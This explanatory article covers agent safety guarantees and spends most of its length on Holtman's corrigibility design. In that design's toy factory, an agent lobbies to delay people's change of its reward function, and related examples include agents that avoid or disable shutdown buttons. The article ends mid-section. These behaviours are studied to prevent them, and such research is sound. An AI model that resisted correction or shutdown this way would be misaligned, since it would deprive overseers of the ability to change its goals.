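# Safety properties of an agent's internals versus measurable conditions in the world

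## Two ways to say that an agent is safe

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Examples include a chess program, a robot that carries parcels, and a language model that books flights. Developers who want to state in advance that an agent is safe can do so in two ways. They can describe how the agent computes its decisions, without referring to its surroundings. Or they can name something in the world that must not happen, such as a person falling into a river, and require the agent to avoid it. The difference matters a lot for agents that learn, because they start work before they know much about what their actions do.

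### Agents, rewards and values

Most of the mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour through trial and reward. A small example from *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) introduces the concepts. A robot has to carry a package over a narrow bridge from the north bank of a river to the south bank. People wander about the area, and if the robot collides with someone on the bridge, that person may fall into the water.

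A state describes the whole situation at one moment, which here means the positions of the robot and each person. An action is something the agent can do in one time step, such as moving left, right, up or down in this example, where those are the only options. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action based on what it observes and remembers. It can be as simple as a table with one action for every state, or as complicated as a large neural network. The reward function assigns a number to each step. In the simplest version of the task, the robot gets 1 when it reaches the delivery point and 0 at every other step, so its goal doesn't take the people on the bridge into account.

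The agent aims for the largest total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. If the rewards at successive steps are R₀, R₁, R₂, …, the discounted sum is R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite even for an agent that runs forever, and it gives the agent a reason to collect rewards sooner. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which γ is 0.99. A reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is then worth 0.86 at the start, and the same reward after 17 steps is worth 0.84. A robot that saves two steps on its way across the bridge therefore gains about 0.02.

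The value function gives the expected discounted sum of rewards from each state onwards if the agent follows a given policy. The expected sum is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

An agent that isn't told how the world works can find a good policy by learning a world model, an estimate of what will follow from each action. To plan, the agent uses the model to predict which states may follow each possible action and with what probability. It then adds up the rewards and values it would find there and takes the action with the highest total. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls such methods model-based and contrasts them with model-free methods, which look for a good policy by trial and error without modeling the environment.

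In Q-learning, the standard model-free example, the agent never predicts where an action will lead. It keeps a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, which estimates the discounted sum of rewards it will collect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. These numbers usually start out random. After every step, the agent moves the number for the action it just took towards the reward it received plus γ times the largest number for the new state. It chooses the action with the largest number for its current state, except when it occasionally makes a random move to explore.

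The choice between a model-based agent and a Q-learning agent determines which part of the agent changes as it learns. In a model-based agent, the engineers can write the decision rule themselves and leave only the predictions to be learned, so the rule stays the same throughout learning. In a Q-learning agent, the learned numbers already rank the actions, so one can say little about how the agent chooses until those numbers have settled.

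### Describing the procedure and describing the world

An internal property is a safety property that refers only to how the agent computes its decisions, not to any particular state of the world. An example is "the robot's choice of move does not depend on the name on the package", which would rule out a robot that forces its way across the bridge for important customers. An engineer can check this property by reading the program. If the name never enters the computation, the property holds in every situation, including ones the robot has never encountered. A camera on the bridge could not show whether the property holds, and neither could watching a single delivery, because one would have to compare two deliveries that are identical except for the name.

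Here, "internals" means the agent's decision procedure as specified: its inputs, what it computes from them, and how it picks an action from the result. Researchers who study neural networks often use the word for activations, the numbers that pass through a network while it runs. A model-based agent may well contain a neural network that nobody can interpret, but an internal property can still hold exactly if it follows from how the procedure uses the network's predictions, whatever those predictions are.

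A world predicate is a statement about the state of the world that is true or false and that a sensor could in principle check, such as "a person is on the bridge". Dargasz builds such statements into the mathematics by attaching to every state a list of the morally relevant facts that are true in it, for instance that someone is drowning. Whether a world predicate is true does not depend on how the robot chose its move. A carefully designed robot can knock someone into the river by accident, while a badly designed one can avoid doing so for years by luck.

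The phrase "safety property" also has an older, narrower meaning in program verification, the field that proves programs correct. There it means that some "bad thing" never happens while the program runs (Alpern and Schneider, 1985, *Defining Liveness*). "Nobody ever goes into the river" fits this definition because a breach happens at an identifiable moment in a single run. The statement about the name on the package does not fit, because only comparing two runs reveals a breach. Work on AI safety uses the phrase for both kinds of statement.

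### Three uses of a world predicate

Once engineers have a world predicate, they still have to decide how to use it, and they can use the same sentence about the river in three ways.

The predicate can become a penalty term, an amount subtracted from the agent's reward when the predicate is true. Dargasz starts with a reward of −1 whenever a person is pushed into the water. Suppose someone is standing on the bridge, and the robot can either wait two steps or barge through. Waiting leads to delivery after 17 steps, worth 0.84, while barging through leads to delivery after 15 steps, worth 0.86 minus any penalty. A penalty of 1 at the eighth step is discounted to 0.92 at the start, so if a push were certain, barging through would be worth −0.06 and the robot would wait. But the robot has to act on its own estimate of the danger. If its world model puts the chance of a push at 1 per cent, the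 expected loss is about 0.01 and the gain from hurrying is about 0.02, so it barges through. The break-even point is just under 2 per cent. A larger penalty lowers that point, but no penalty will stop a robot whose model assigns a push zero probability.

Engineers can instead take the predicate out of the reward and make it a constraint. The agent then looks for the best policy among those that respect a limit, and no amount of reward can justify a violation. Dargasz rewrites the same example in this form, where each push counts as 1 and the permitted total is 0. But if the rules also set the permitted number of drownings to 0, the robot may face situations where every available action is forbidden.

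However, some constraints in the literature allow occasional violations. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven common formulations. The most popular limits the expected total cost, while the strictest require the cost to stay under its threshold at every step with probability 1. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that its own definition of safety, a limit on expected cost, does not guarantee safety in each individual run. With a limit of 0.01 on the bridge, the robot could push an average of one person into the river per hundred deliveries and still comply. The two kinds of constraint are equivalent only when the limit is exactly 0, because costs are never negative and an expected cost of zero therefore rules out any positive probability of a push. But observing a finite number of deliveries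 cannot confirm that the expected cost is exactly zero.

Writing a constraint down is also much easier than respecting it while the agent is still learning. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the common methods for constrained problems generally do not guarantee that the constraint holds throughout learning. Their own method comes closer. If the initial policy is safe, then with high probability any violation stays below a small bound throughout training. That bound depends on the bias in the agent's estimates and on how many trial runs it makes between updates. This guarantee requires somebody to supply a safe initial policy. If the initial policy is unsafe, the violation shrinks towards the bound over time. The team used the method to train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, although some of the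 proof's assumptions did not hold in those experiments.

The remaining use is as a hidden score, which evaluators use to judge the agent but never show it. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built test worlds of at most ten by ten cells and gave each one two functions. The agent observes the reward function and learns from it. The performance function, which the agent does not observe, measures what the designers actually want, including safety. On the bridge, the robot would still collect 1 for each delivery, while the evaluators would subtract points for every push from a score it never sees. Leike and colleagues tested two learning agents that were recent at the time. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but did poorly on the performance function where the two functions differed. The researchers had expected this, because neither agent was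 designed to pursue a goal it could not observe.

A hidden score therefore guarantees nothing by itself. It is useful because it can reveal harm that the reward function leaves out. But a good score only covers the situations that were tested, and each performance function in these test worlds was tailored to a single world.

### Holtman's claim

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Koen Holtman, July 2020) contrasts the two kinds of guarantee. The paper is about how people could keep the ability to correct the goals of a hypothetical agent with artificial general intelligence (AGI) after switching it on. Holtman proves that an agent of a particular design acts as if its current goals will never change (S1) and is indifferent to who or what controls the signals that could change them (S2). Both are internal properties, and neither refers to a condition that a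 sensor could report, such as a broken vase or a restrained human.

Holtman therefore concludes that a learning agent can be designed to satisfy S2 from switch-on, the first moment it acts in its real environment. Other safety properties refer to side effects, which are changes in the world that the task did not call for and the reward does not count. A learning agent will typically be unable to satisfy these properties with perfect reliability after switch-on, because "by definition it will have imperfect knowledge about the effects of its actions".

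The bridge shows why this is plausible. At switch-on the robot's world model may be badly wrong about what happens in a collision. If it estimates the chance of a push at 1 per cent and the true figure is 90, the robot will barge through even though the penalty term is working as designed. The statement about the name on the package still holds, because the bad model leads to the same bad moves for every customer. This requires a decision rule that the engineers can write down separately from whatever the agent learns, which is why Holtman builds the learning agent around a world model. Holtman notes that a typical Q-learning agent that starts with random values is unlikely to satisfy S2 exactly from the beginning.

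The word "typically" is important in that claim. Training in a simulator before switch-on can make the robot's knowledge much better, though hardly perfect. If the designers know the bridge well, they can also give the robot a starting policy that they have already shown to be safe, or fence off the bridge, and then the guarantee rests on what they know. A robot bolted to the north bank will never push anyone off the bridge, even when it has just been switched on and has learned nothing. A guarantee about the world can therefore be possible at switch-on, but the argument shows that it needs correct knowledge of the world from some source other than an agent that has yet to learn.

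Internal properties have a weakness too, since they can be true of an agent without making it much safer. For example, a robot that ignores the name on a package may still push every person it meets into the river. Holtman does not treat the two approaches as rivals, and accepts that a penalty term for restraining a human could sometimes make the design more robust. Exactness alone is therefore a poor basis for ranking safety guarantees. It also matters what each one guarantees, from what moment it holds, and what it leaves uncovered.

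## A car factory whose goals can be changed

Holtman first proves S1 and S2 for an agent that already knows exactly what each of its actions will do. In the example, the agent runs a car factory in a toy world for 25 time steps. The agent has only one way to interfere with the people who set its goals, so it is easy to see when it interferes and what it gains.

### Why the agent lobbies

The factory can build petrol cars or electric cars. At first the agent gets a reward of 2 for every petrol car and 1 for every electric car. Meanwhile, people are turning against petrol. After the agent's sixth action, they send it a new reward function through the input terminal, which they can also use to make it stop. The agent then gets −2 for every petrol car and still gets 1 for every electric car.

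In each time step the agent can build 10 petrol cars or 10 electric cars. It can instead build 9 petrol cars and spend the remaining resources on lobbying, which delays the people's decision by L steps, where L is the agent's lobbying power. Holtman counts an agent as perfectly safe in this world if it never lobbies.

Suppose L is 1, and ignore discounting for now. For each step of lobbying, the agent makes one fewer petrol car and loses 2 units of reward. But lobbying also delays the change by one step, which replaces an electric step worth 10 with a petrol step worth 20, so the agent gains 8 overall. Without lobbying, 6 petrol steps and 19 electric steps add up to 310. Lobbying once raises the total to 318. If the agent lobbies 19 times, the factory closes before the change happens, and the total is 462.

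Holtman simulated this unprotected agent with lobbying power L set to values from 0 to 5. He had already run an earlier version of the factory in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020), with more values of L and a discount factor of 0.9. An agent with no lobbying power never lobbies, since it would lose a car and gain nothing. At 0.1 and 0.2 it lobbies once, just before the change, because even a fraction of a step's delay gives it one more full step of petrol production.

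When its lobbying power L is between 0.4 and 0.8, the agent lobbies almost all the time. Each step of lobbying delays the change by L steps, and the agent can lobby during those too, so constant lobbying stretches the original 6 steps to about 6 + 6L + 6L² + … = 6/(1 − L). That is 12 steps when L is 0.5 and 30 when L is 0.8, and the factory exists for fewer than 30 steps. When L is 1 or more, the agent can delay the change for the whole run. It needs to lobby less often as L grows, in every second step when L is 2 and in every fifth when L is 5.

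Choosing the rewards more carefully might remove the incentive. In the earlier paper, Holtman varied the reward for an electric car after the change, with lobbying power fixed at 0.6. The agent did not lobby when the reward was exactly 2, because electric production was then worth as much as petrol production had been. It lobbied for a later change when the reward was below 2 and for an earlier one when it was above 2. But people would have to choose the reward before they start the agent. If they choose it only when they make the change, the agent can gain by influencing their choice.

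### Compensating the agent for the change

Holtman's solution puts one reward function inside another. People send the inner one, called the payload reward function, through the terminal and can replace it as often as they like. The agent maximizes the outer one, called the container reward function, which is fixed and refers at each step to the current payload reward function.

This arrangement would be dangerous on its own, because the agent could gain an unlimited amount by persuading people to send a payload that gives an infinite reward at every step. Designers could add penalties for manipulation, but Holtman points out that an agent with so much at stake would be very motivated to find loopholes in them. Holtman instead adds a balancing term, which compensates the agent exactly for each change of payload. Stuart Armstrong came up with the idea of letting the agent calculate the compensation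 itself at the moment of the change.

To write this down, Holtman splits the state of the world into three parts, (i, p, x). The first part, i, is the payload reward function that the terminal is sending now, and p is the one it was sending one step earlier. Everything else is in x, including the people's state of mind and the terminal as a physical object. The agent needs p only to register that a change has happened. A condition called C1 makes sure that p is always an accurate record:

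C1: if P(i′, p′, x′ | i, p, x, a) > 0, then p′ = i.

Here P is the probability that action a leads from the state (i, p, x) to the state (i′, p′, x′). Writing s for the first state and s′ for the second, the container reward for the step is

R(s, s′) = i(x, x′) + Vₚ(s) − Vᵢ(s).

The first term is the reward under the current payload. Vₚ(s) is the value of state s to an agent that keeps the previous payload p forever and acts optimally for it, and Vᵢ(s) is the same for the current payload i. The last two terms form the balancing term, and they cancel as long as nobody changes the payload, because i equals p. For one step after each change they differ, and the agent receives what it would have earned under the old payload minus what it can earn under the new one.

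When the change comes after the sixth action, 19 steps remain. Permanent petrol production would bring 380 in that time and electric production will bring 190, so the balancing term is the difference, 190. The agent has already earned 120, so its total is 120 + 190 + 190 = 500, the same as it would get from building petrol cars for all 25 steps. If it lobbies once, it earns 138 in the first seven steps, then 180 from electric cars and 180 from the balancing term, for a total of 498.

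| What the agent does (L = 1, no discounting) | Total without the balancing term | Total with the balancing term |
|---|---|---|
| Never lobbies; change after step 6 | 310 | 500 |
| Lobbies once; change after step 7 | 318 | 498 |
| Lobbies 19 times; no change before the factory closes | 462 | 462 |

With the balancing term, lobbying brings the agent no benefit and lowers its utility by 2 per step. In Holtman's simulations, this agent never lobbied at any power from 0 to 5, and it switched to electric cars as soon as the people asked. It would switch back just as readily if they changed their minds again, even if that damaged the climate. Holtman stresses that the design makes the agent safer, not the whole toy world.

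### The two properties and their proofs

Simulations cover a handful of lobbying powers in one small world. S1 and S2 are general statements about the agent's decision rule. Let π be the policy of the agent with the container reward function, and πᵢ the policy of an agent that has the current payload i permanently built in. Then S1 is the following:

S1: π(s) = πᵢ(s) for every state s = (i, p, x), provided that C1 holds.

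The agent always does exactly what it would do if its current payload could never change. Holtman proves this by induction on the number of steps the agent has left. Let U(s) be the value of a state s to the agent with the container reward function. In the same induction, Holtman also proves that U(s) = Vₚ(s), which means that the agent always expects exactly as much value as if it had kept the previous payload forever. With no steps left, both sides of this equation are zero.

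Now assume that the claim is true with n steps left, and give the agent one more. It picks the action with the highest expected value of

i(x, x′) + Vₚ(s) − Vᵢ(s) + γU(s′),

where γ is the discount factor. By assumption, U(s′) equals the value of s′ to an agent that keeps p′ forever. C1 says that p′ is i, so U(s′) can be replaced with Vᵢ(s′). The balancing term depends only on the state the agent is already in. It adds the same amount to every action and cannot affect the choice. What remains is

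i(x, x′) + γVᵢ(s′),

which is exactly what an agent with a permanent payload i would maximize. The two agents therefore choose the same action, provided they break ties in the same way.

The claim about values follows too. The highest expected value of the remaining expression is Vᵢ(s) by definition, and adding the balancing term back gives

U(s) = Vᵢ(s) + Vₚ(s) − Vᵢ(s) = Vₚ(s).

So the claim holds for n + 1 steps, and hence for any number. For an agent that runs forever, Holtman takes the limit, which exists because γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. (The last step of the published proof prints Vᵢ where the induction gives Vₚ, but correcting this slip leaves the result intact.)

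This argument uses the form of the container reward function and C1 but assumes nothing else about P, so it holds for every environment that fits the model, not only the car factory. It also allows any number of changes, whereas the earlier paper covered a single button that switched the agent between two fixed reward functions.

S2 is about who or what controls the terminal. Holtman splits the probability of the next state into two factors, T(i′ | s, a) for the next signal from the terminal and W(x′ | s, a) for the rest of the world. Two worlds can then have the same W but a different T. In one of them the people might decide by vote, while in the other a thief controls the terminal, or the agent itself does. Let π¹ and π² be the policies of the agent in these two worlds:

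S2: π¹(s) = π²(s) for every state s, provided that C1 and C2 hold.

C2: W(x′ | i₁, p₁, x, a) = W(x′ | i₂, p₂, x, a) for all signals i₁, p₁, i₂ and p₂.

C2 means that changing the signal inside the agent's compute core, the hardware and software that run its decision procedure, affects the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. The proof of S2 starts from S1, which allows Holtman to replace the agent in each world with one that has a permanent payload. The rewards of such an agent depend only on x and x′, and a second induction shows that its future value depends only on x. The probabilities in T then add up to 1, so the calculation doesn't depend on which T is used. Because of C2, W doesn't depend on the signals either, so no difference between the two worlds can affect the agent's choice.

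These conditions make S2 narrower than it may sound. The signals i and p are digital copies inside the compute core, while the physical terminal belongs to x. An agent can satisfy S2 and still take the terminal apart for spare parts.

In the earlier paper, Holtman gave the agent one action that pressed the stop button and another that disabled it, and varied how many cars the factory made while the agent did either. If production fell by 1 per cent, the agent left the button alone. If production stayed the same, it had no preference, and if production rose by 1 per cent, it either pressed the button or disabled it. Indifference removes the reward for controlling the button, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to protect it. Holtman proposes building the button so that tampering with it always leaves the agent worse off.

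### Planning as if nothing will change

The drawback of S1 is that an agent that plans as if its payload were permanent will prepare badly for a change. Holtman shows this by offering the agent an investment at one time step. If it accepts, it builds nothing during that step, but can then make 16 petrol cars per step instead of 10. The agent loses 20 units of production by investing and gains 12 more in each petrol step, so it comes out ahead after two steps.

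Unprotected agents invest in new equipment only if they can recover the cost before the change, which they may also lobby to delay. The agent with the balancing term invests even when the offer comes at step 6, just before the switch to electric cars, and then never uses the equipment. It invests because it decides as if it would always make petrol cars, in which case the equipment would bring in 228 over the 19 remaining steps.

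The agent's world model predicts the change perfectly, so it would be wrong to say that the agent believes the change will never come. The balancing term alters what the agent gains from a change but does not affect its predictions. In the earlier paper, Holtman warns that even the phrase "as if the button will never be pressed" is inaccurate in some corner cases, because the agent uses its exact prediction of the press in its calculations.

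Holtman calls this trait bureaucratic blindness and regards it as partly desirable. A well-run government agency keeps processing grants for solar panels under the current rules until the rules change, even if its staff know that the scheme is failing. Similarly, companies often tell project teams to plan as if their goals and budget will stay the same. A team that does so has no reason to spend resources lobbying management, which helps keep management in control.

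But the blindness can also destroy something that people will need later. In another version of the factory, the equipment for electric cars breaks beyond repair at step 10 unless the agent stops production at step 3 to maintain it. An unprotected agent with a lobbying power of 0.2 does the maintenance. The agent with the balancing term skips it, because stopping would lose 20 units and bring no benefit to a factory that always made petrol cars. It switches to electric cars when the people ask, but after the breakdown it stands idle until the end of the run, and the people lose roughly 150 electric cars.

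Holtman repairs this by adding a penalty term to the petrol payload. The new payload equals the old one, except that it subtracts 10,000 whenever

V_E(x) < 5,

where V_E(x) is the value of the current situation to an agent that permanently has the electric payload. A working factory earns such an agent 10 per step, so a value below 5 means that the factory has lost its ability to make electric cars, or has almost lost it. With this payload the agent carries out the maintenance at step 3. S1 still holds, because the penalty is part of the payload and the agent simply plans as if that payload were permanent.

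The same method can keep other options open. Holtman suggests listing payloads that people might want later, such as one for making paperclips, and adding a penalty for losing the ability to serve each of them. People can adjust these penalties through the terminal. However, the agent has no reason to preserve an ability that nobody listed.

The agent works out V_E(x) by planning with its own world model, so this penalty, unlike one for knocking someone off a bridge, needs no sensor that detects the damage directly. This works perfectly here because the model is perfect, but an agent that doesn't know its equipment will break has no reason to maintain it.

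### Earlier indifference methods

An agent is indifferent to a feature of the world if its expected reward doesn't depend on that feature, so it gains nothing by controlling it. In 2010, Armstrong proposed a way to achieve this for an agent with an off button. Others had suggested making the agent believe that nobody would ever press the button. Armstrong objected that this belief is hard to define precisely, and that giving false beliefs to a very capable system could have unpredictable effects. He thought it safer to leave the beliefs alone and change the rewards so that the agent values being shut down as much as continuing to run.

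Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, extended this to agents whose goals change. Suppose an agent maximizes a utility function u, which assigns a number to every possible course of events, and people want it to maximize v instead. They send a signal that almost certainly gets through but has a minute chance of failing for good. After the change, the agent's utility function becomes

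v − E(v | u → v) + E(u | u → u),

plus constants left over from earlier changes. The first expectation is the amount of v the agent expects if the change goes through, and the second is the amount of u it expects if the signal fails. They correspond to Vᵢ and Vₚ in Holtman's balancing term. Armstrong proves that such an agent purely maximizes u before the change and v afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the transition. The paper also acknowledges the cost that later appears in Holtman's factory: the agent will give up anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain now.

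*Indifference and compensatory rewards* (Armstrong, 2017) describes all such results as corrective rewards, each equal to the difference between two expected values. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies this to a robot at a concert. The robot first gives wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. Half the visitors are old enough, and judging by appearance is right two times out of three. Staff check 1 per cent of visitors, and the robot's reward falls by 1 for each mistake they find.

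The robot's expected reward is about 0.50 per visitor if it decides by appearance who gets a wristband, but 0.99 if it gives everyone one. The solution is to treat the door and the bar as two jobs with separate rewards and give the robot a corrective reward in between. This cancels whatever the robot would gain at the bar from extra wristbands, so at the door it decides by appearance again.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also show that indifference to an event can produce the same behavior as disbelief in it. Suppose an agent cannot influence the probability of some event. If it receives a fixed reward whenever the event happens, whatever it has done, it will act exactly as if it considered the event impossible. Outcomes in which the event happens are worth the same under every policy, so they don't affect which policy it chooses. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists "indifference" and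 "ignorance" as two ways to stop an agent from resisting changes, and notes that they are equivalent in a certain sense. Holtman's agent has both, since S1 is a form of ignorance and S2 is a form of indifference.

How the compensation is calculated affects whether the agent still has a reason to avoid shutdown. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version in which an agent that gets shut down receives what it would have expected to earn from that point on. The agent may still have a reason to take a route that avoids the button if it would earn more that way. Basing the compensation on what the agent would have earned if it had avoided shutdown would remove this reason. Holtman's balancing term also starts from the situation the agent has reached after the change. This makes no difference in the first toy world, because the change affects only the signal. In a second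 one, where people may attack a factory that ignores the signal, the agent again does some lobbying.

### Control incentives in causal diagrams

Holtman compares S2 to two properties from another line of research, "zero value of control" and "no control incentive". Researchers define both with causal influence diagrams, which have a node for each decision, reward and other relevant variable, and arrows that show what influences what.

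A variable has positive value of control if the agent could do better by setting it directly. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, trace the idea back to work from 1986 and state it as an inequality between two maxima:

max E(U) over all policies < max E(U) over all policies and all ways of setting the variable.

U is the agent's total utility. In the factory, an unprotected agent with a lobbying power of 1 can earn at most 462. If it could set the terminal's signal itself, it would keep the petrol payload and earn 500, so the signal has positive value of control. The agent with the balancing term gets 500 whether or not it sets the signal. This doesn't depend on the specific numbers, because the first induction gives U(s) = Vₚ(s) and the second shows that Vₚ(s) is the same no matter what controls the terminal. The value of controlling it is therefore zero for this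 agent.

However, an agent may value control that it cannot get. A chess program would always benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, even if it can do nothing to make this happen. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, therefore define a control incentive, which requires that control is both useful and possible. They imagine the agent making a different decision that affects only the variable in question and what follows from it. The agent has a control incentive if, under every optimal policy, this would change its expected utility in at least one situation that can arise. Everitt and colleagues later called this an instrumental control incentive.

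Carey and colleagues also prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to a reward. If there is no such path, the agent has no incentive to control the variable, whatever the numbers are. If there is one, some numbers would create the incentive, but the actual numbers may not.

The factory is an example of this second possibility. Lobbying influences the people, the people change the signal, and the signal affects the reward. Holtman found that the best available diagram of the agent with the balancing term fits the unprotected agent equally well. This is because the balancing term removes the incentive to lobby by making the amounts cancel, and the diagram's arrows don't show amounts.

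Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, deal with this by diagramming the agent's objective as well as the world. An indifferent agent plans as if its earlier decisions had no influence on the later instruction, so the diagram of its objective has no path from those decisions to the instruction. The paper also describes causal indifference, a variant Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. Here the agent looks for the policy that does best across two imagined worlds, one where someone from outside sets the instruction to "continue" and one where they set it to "shut down". The agent cannot influence the instruction in either world, so it has no reason to lobby for either instruction, but it has a reason to prepare for both.

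An agent of this kind would probably maintain the equipment for electric cars, because doing so sacrifices little in the petrol world and saves most of the production in the electric one. But its designers would have to give it both reward functions in advance, whereas Holtman's terminal can accept a payload that nobody had thought of when the agent started.

Carey and Everitt also point out that indifference alone doesn't ensure that people give the right instruction, because an indifferent agent can still fail to tell its operators what they need to know. So they define a stronger property, shutdown instructability, in terms of what the agent does and the results. The agent must shut down whenever someone asks it to, and it must make sure that people ask whenever letting it continue would be worse for them. It must also be possible to shut it down without making people worse off than a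 neutral baseline.

They consider such a definition easier to test than one about the agent's intentions, because testers don't need access to the agent's internals. However, two of the three requirements refer to what is actually good for the people involved. To check them, testers would need to know people's true preferences and the effects of the agent's actions, whereas Holtman's proofs of S1 and S2 require neither.

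## The same factory run by an agent that has learned nothing yet

The agent with the balancing term knew from the start how many cars each action would produce and how long lobbying would delay the people's decision. No real agent starts with this knowledge, so Holtman designs a version with finite memory and computing power that has to learn these things while it works. He proves that S2 applies to it from its first action. Engineers could build it around any learning system that finishes its calculations in finite time, including one that nobody can interpret.

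### How the learning agent works

At the start of each time step, the compute core receives the terminal signals i and p and sensor readings. The readings show only part of x, the state of the rest of the world, so the agent keeps an estimate X of it. X is a collection of probability distributions, one for each quantity the agent tracks, such as the position of a robot's gripper or the number of petrol cars it built in the last step. When new readings arrive, the agent uses them to update X. If no sensor points at the gripper for a while, the distribution for its position may widen, and the agent may eventually drop it to save memory.

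The agent has no access to the true state, so the payload reward function now has to score these estimates. For example, a payload for petrol cars takes the average of the distribution for the number of petrol cars.

The agent learns its world model in two separate parts. Tₜ, the terminal part at time step t, predicts the next payload signal. Wₜ predicts the next estimate of everything else. After each step, the agent adds what it did and what followed to a record, and it fits both parts to that record. The designers decide how the two parts fit together:

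P(i′, p′, X′ | i, p, X, a) = Tₜ(i′ | i, p, X, a) · Wₜ(X′ | X, a) if p′ = i, and 0 otherwise.

This formula stays the same no matter what the agent learns. It gives zero probability to any future in which p′ differs from the payload the terminal is sending now, so C1 is true in every model the agent can have. C2 is also true, because Wₜ takes only the estimate X and the action a as inputs, so the signals cannot affect its predictions.

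To choose an action, the agent looks a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores everything after that. It takes the first action of the best plan, updates its model and plans again. The balancing term has to match the number of steps left in the plan, and Holtman's proof treats it this way. (The published definition, taken literally, always uses the full length. In a two-step plan where the people switch to electric cars after the first step, this would pay the agent 20 for a change that costs it 10, and so give it a reason to bring the change about. The proof holds once the definition matches it.)

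### The first step with a random model

The record is empty when the agent is switched on. Designers can give the agent some prior knowledge or let both parts of the model start as random functions.

Suppose Wₜ and Tₜ are random functions, and the agent plans one step ahead. Wₜ predicts that building petrol cars will produce 3 cars and that lobbying will produce 7, when the true numbers are 10 and 9. Tₜ predicts that after a step of lobbying, the terminal will still be sending the petrol payload with probability 0.9. Each petrol car is worth 2, so the expected reward for lobbying is 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 14 = 14. If Tₜ gave a probability of 0.2 instead, the expected reward would still be 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 14 = 14. The current payload determines the reward for this step, so the next signal makes no difference.

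The same thing happens in longer plans. As in the proof of S2, the agent chooses as if the current payload i were permanent, and Tₜ drops out of the calculation. Let B(n, X) be the most reward the agent can expect in n steps from X under a permanent payload i. Then B(0, X) = 0, and

B(n + 1, X) = the maximum over all actions a of Σ Wₜ(X′ | X, a) · [i(X, X′) + γB(n, X′)],

where the sum runs over all possible next estimates X′. Tₜ does not appear in this formula, so no model of the terminal, however wrong, can affect the agent's choice. It follows that designers don't need to let the agent learn Tₜ at all. Holtman mentions a variant with a fixed rule which predicts that the signal will never change, and states without proof that it behaves the same way.

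With this random model, the agent lobbies first, since it expects 14 from lobbying and 6 from building cars. S2 still holds, because the agent lobbies out of a mistake about cars and would do so whether the people, a thief or the agent itself controlled the terminal. It may keep lobbying even after it has counted the 9 cars, because it still expects only 3 from the alternative.

### A real terminal that breaks the conditions

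C1 and C2 hold in the agent's model by construction but may not hold in the real factory. Suppose a faulty terminal sends random noise for p instead of the previous payload. Apart from Tₜ, p enters the calculation only through the balancing term, which adds the same amount to every action. The noise therefore cannot change what the agent does. Holtman speculates that some learning systems might make worse predictions if the real terminal violates the conditions, which could make the agent less safe in ways that S2 doesn't cover.

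A violation of C2 can matter more. For example, a screen in the factory hall might display the payload in the compute core, and the workers might work faster while it shows petrol. Wₜ has no input for the payload, so it cannot represent this connection directly. But the screen, the workers and public opinion are all part of X, and Wₜ can learn from the record that the workers stay fast for as long as the public favours petrol. The agent then has a reason to lobby, because public support for petrol keeps the workers fast. S2 is still formally true, because replacing Tₜ would change nothing, but in practice the agent now benefits from keeping the terminal's signal as it is.

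### Does S2 assume the same record?

S2 compares the agent's choices in two worlds that differ only in who or what controls the terminal. A learning agent's choices also depend on its record, so it matters whether the comparison assumes the same record in both worlds. If the entire record had to be the same, S2 would be trivial, because any deterministic program gives the same output for the same inputs and memory, regardless of who will control a terminal later.

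The split model makes S2 more than that. Two agents that received different signals in the past and learned different versions of Tₜ will still make the same choice if their current payload, estimate X and Wₜ are the same.

However, different payloads can lead to a different Wₜ. Suppose the people in one world send the electric payload after step 6, and the people in the other send it after step 20. Both agents then have the same payload, but the first has 14 steps of experience with electric cars and the second has none. They may act differently because the second agent can only guess how electric production works. At the first step, both records are empty, so two agents that start with the same random model have the same Wₜ.

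The agent doesn't try to exploit this effect by influencing its own training, because it uses its current Wₜ for the whole plan and doesn't predict how new data will change Wₜ. But Holtman notes that interventions may still bias an agent's learning in a way that makes further interventions more or less likely, with much the same result as lobbying.

### Why Q-learning doesn't give the same guarantee

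A Q-learning agent has no separate model of the terminal that designers could isolate. Everything it learns goes into one table of numbers that it uses to rank its actions. Its first choice depends only on the random starting table and the current state, so it can't depend on who controls the terminal. After the first update, its choices can start to depend on that.

Suppose the largest starting number is 0.9 for the state the agent will reach if the terminal keeps sending petrol, and 0.2 for the same state with the electric payload. With γ at 0.9, the agent moves the number for its last action towards the reward plus 0.81 in the first case, and towards the reward plus 0.18 in the second. The signal alone has changed how the agent ranks its actions. The balancing term is supposed to cancel such differences, but this agent would also have to estimate the term's values, Vₚ and Vᵢ, from experience,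 so the amounts will only cancel exactly once all the estimates are right. In Holtman's learning agent, the same difference in signals goes into Tₜ, where it has no effect.

### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

Some results about interruption cover Q-learning, but they describe what happens after unlimited learning. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. This reduces the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

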